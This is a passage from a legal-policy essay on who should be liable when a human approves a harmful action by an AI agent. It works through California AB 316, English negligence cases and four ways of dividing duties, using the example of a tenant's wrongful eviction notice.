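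Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that somebody else was at fault, so a rule meant to stop companies from blaming software could give them a reason to blame the people who approve its actions. For example, a landlord sued by a tenant couldn't argue that the agent acted on its own, but might argue that the approver should have caught the error, especially if the approver worked for an outside firm.

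In England the answer depends mostly on the general law of negligence. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, which means it must pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. But if the employee owed the tenant no duty of care, the employee has not wronged her, and the association is not liable on this ground. A personal duty of care can help even tenants who would never sue an employee, because it gives them a claim against the employer.

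It is uncertain whether a court would recognise such a duty. English judges are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss unless the defendant took responsibility for the claimant's interests. *Merrett v Babb* (2001) shows that an employee can sometimes be found to have done so. Babb, a surveyor employed by a small firm, carelessly valued a house for a mortgage lender, and the buyer relied on the valuation. By the time she sued, the firm's owner was bankrupt and its insurance had ended. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that Babb was personally liable. The tenant's claim would be weaker, because a surveyor is a professional who signs a report that a buyer is likely to rely on, whereas the tenant has never heard of the housing employee.

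An employer that has paid damages for an employee's negligence may try to recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), after a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers paid the father, then claimed the money back from the son in the company's name. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. An employee who approves AI actions would be safer with a written indemnity than relying on the insurers' agreement.

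### Four ways to divide the duty

A legislature could assign the duties owed to the tenant who lost £4,000 in several ways. It could make the employee her fiduciary, with a trustee's duty of care as well. It could impose a duty of care on the employee but no duty of loyalty. It could make the association the fiduciary and treat the employee as its instrument. Or it could split the duties, so that the employee owes her honesty and must disclose conflicts of interest, while the association must give the employee time, information and the freedom to refuse.

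| Arrangement | Who pays the £4,000 | Who has most reason to change | Who would take the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee as fiduciary | The employee, if they can | The employee, mainly by refusing more | People with insurance, or with nothing to lose |
| Employee owes care only | The association, if the employee was careless | The association, a little | Most people, if the association covers them |
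| Association as fiduciary | The association | The association | Almost anyone |
| Split duties | The association, if it failed to provide the conditions | The association for the workload, the employee for honesty | People willing to say that they cannot keep up |

Making the employee a fiduciary would often protect nobody, even though it looks like the most protective option. On the earlier figures, a typical approver lets through 43 harmful notices a year. If each cost a household £4,000, the employee would owe £172,000 a year, far more than anyone earns for approving notices. Most tenants would go unpaid unless the association provided an indemnity or insurance, in which case the association would be paying anyway. The risk would deter careful people from taking the job, and those who took it would be safest refusing nearly everything. The employee would also owe loyalty to a tenant whom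 the employer wants to evict.

This arrangement suits professional protectors better because they can charge for the risk, insure against it and decline families they lack the time to serve. Many of them, including the Bermudian protectors, are companies that act through their staff. The company, not the clerk who reads the trustees' papers, owes the duty to the family. The law on protectors is therefore a weaker precedent for placing such a duty on an individual employee than it first appears.

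A duty of care without loyalty avoids the conflict with the employer and usually makes the association pay through vicarious liability. But if a court asks what a careful person could have done in two minutes, the employee may have met that standard, and the tenant then has no claim against the employee or, through the employee, against the association. The tenant in the example would probably win, because checking the rent account takes a few seconds, but a tenant whose crucial letter was on page 40 of the file would probably lose. An association could weaken such claims by giving its staff less time, unless the law also made it answer for its own staffing decisions.

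Making the association the fiduciary puts the duty on the party that can change the queue and afford insurance. This works well for an organisation that is already a fiduciary for the people affected, as Cigna accepted it was under the benefits statute. But the association is a landlord, and a landlord that owed its tenants single-minded loyalty could hardly evict anyone, so "fiduciary" would have to mean something much weaker in its case.

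Treating the employee as an instrument also makes problems harder to discover. An employee with no duty to the tenant has less reason to disclose that the flat would go to their sister, and the association cannot deal with a conflict it does not know about. People who think of themselves as instruments are less likely to report that the agent has started to confuse accounts.

The split gives each party duties it can perform. The employee can be honest however long the queue is. Honesty includes refusing to mark an unopened file as reviewed, so a duty of honesty rules out much of what is wrong with rubber-stamping without requiring anyone to read 200 files. Only the association can supply the time, information and freedom to refuse. If it allowed two minutes for a decision that takes ten, the tenant could point to that failure without having to prove that the employee was careless. The employee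 would answer only for lying or for hiding a conflict of interest.

However, this split does not cover an employee who is careless under good conditions. Suppose the association allows ten minutes, shows the full rent account and never punishes a refusal. The employee opens the file, daydreams and approves the notice. Nobody has broken a duty under the split, yet the tenant has lost her home through carelessness. The association could discipline the employee, but that would not help the tenant. The split would also need to make the association pay for its staff's careless approvals, whether or not the employee owed the tenant a duty of care. This would cost the association little if the conditions were as good as it claimed.

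Making the association pay for every harmful notice, and leaving it to work out how to prevent them, may not be enough to change the approvers' workload. Suppose four more approvers would cost £140,000 a year and would raise the number of harmful notices caught from seven to 38. At £4,000 each, the 31 extra catches would save the association £124,000, which is less than the approvers would cost. If only a quarter of wronged tenants claimed, the saving would be £31,000. The association might still pay for a cheaper improvement, such as showing the rent account beside the draft notice. But a tenant's home is worth more to her than her removal costs, which is a good reason to require adequate time for approvers directly, as well as charging the association for harmful notices.

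"Adequate time" is vague, and an association could argue about it for as long as McLean's trust argued about damages. Green's proposal suggests a more definite standard, under which the association would have to use planted errors to show that its staff catch most harmful notices at the pace it sets. The association could rig this test with easy errors, so someone outside it should choose them.

The split matters less for the programmer, who alone decides how long to spend on each command. If the programmer works for a company that wants 50 approvals an hour, the company is in the association's position and should answer for that target. A volunteer who contributes to a shared project at weekends has no employer to pay for mistakes and no fee to spend on insurance. Many open-source licences therefore exclude liability for defects, as an exoneration clause does in a trust deed. People who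 use the code accept those terms when they take it, but the tenant accepted no such terms when she rented her flat.
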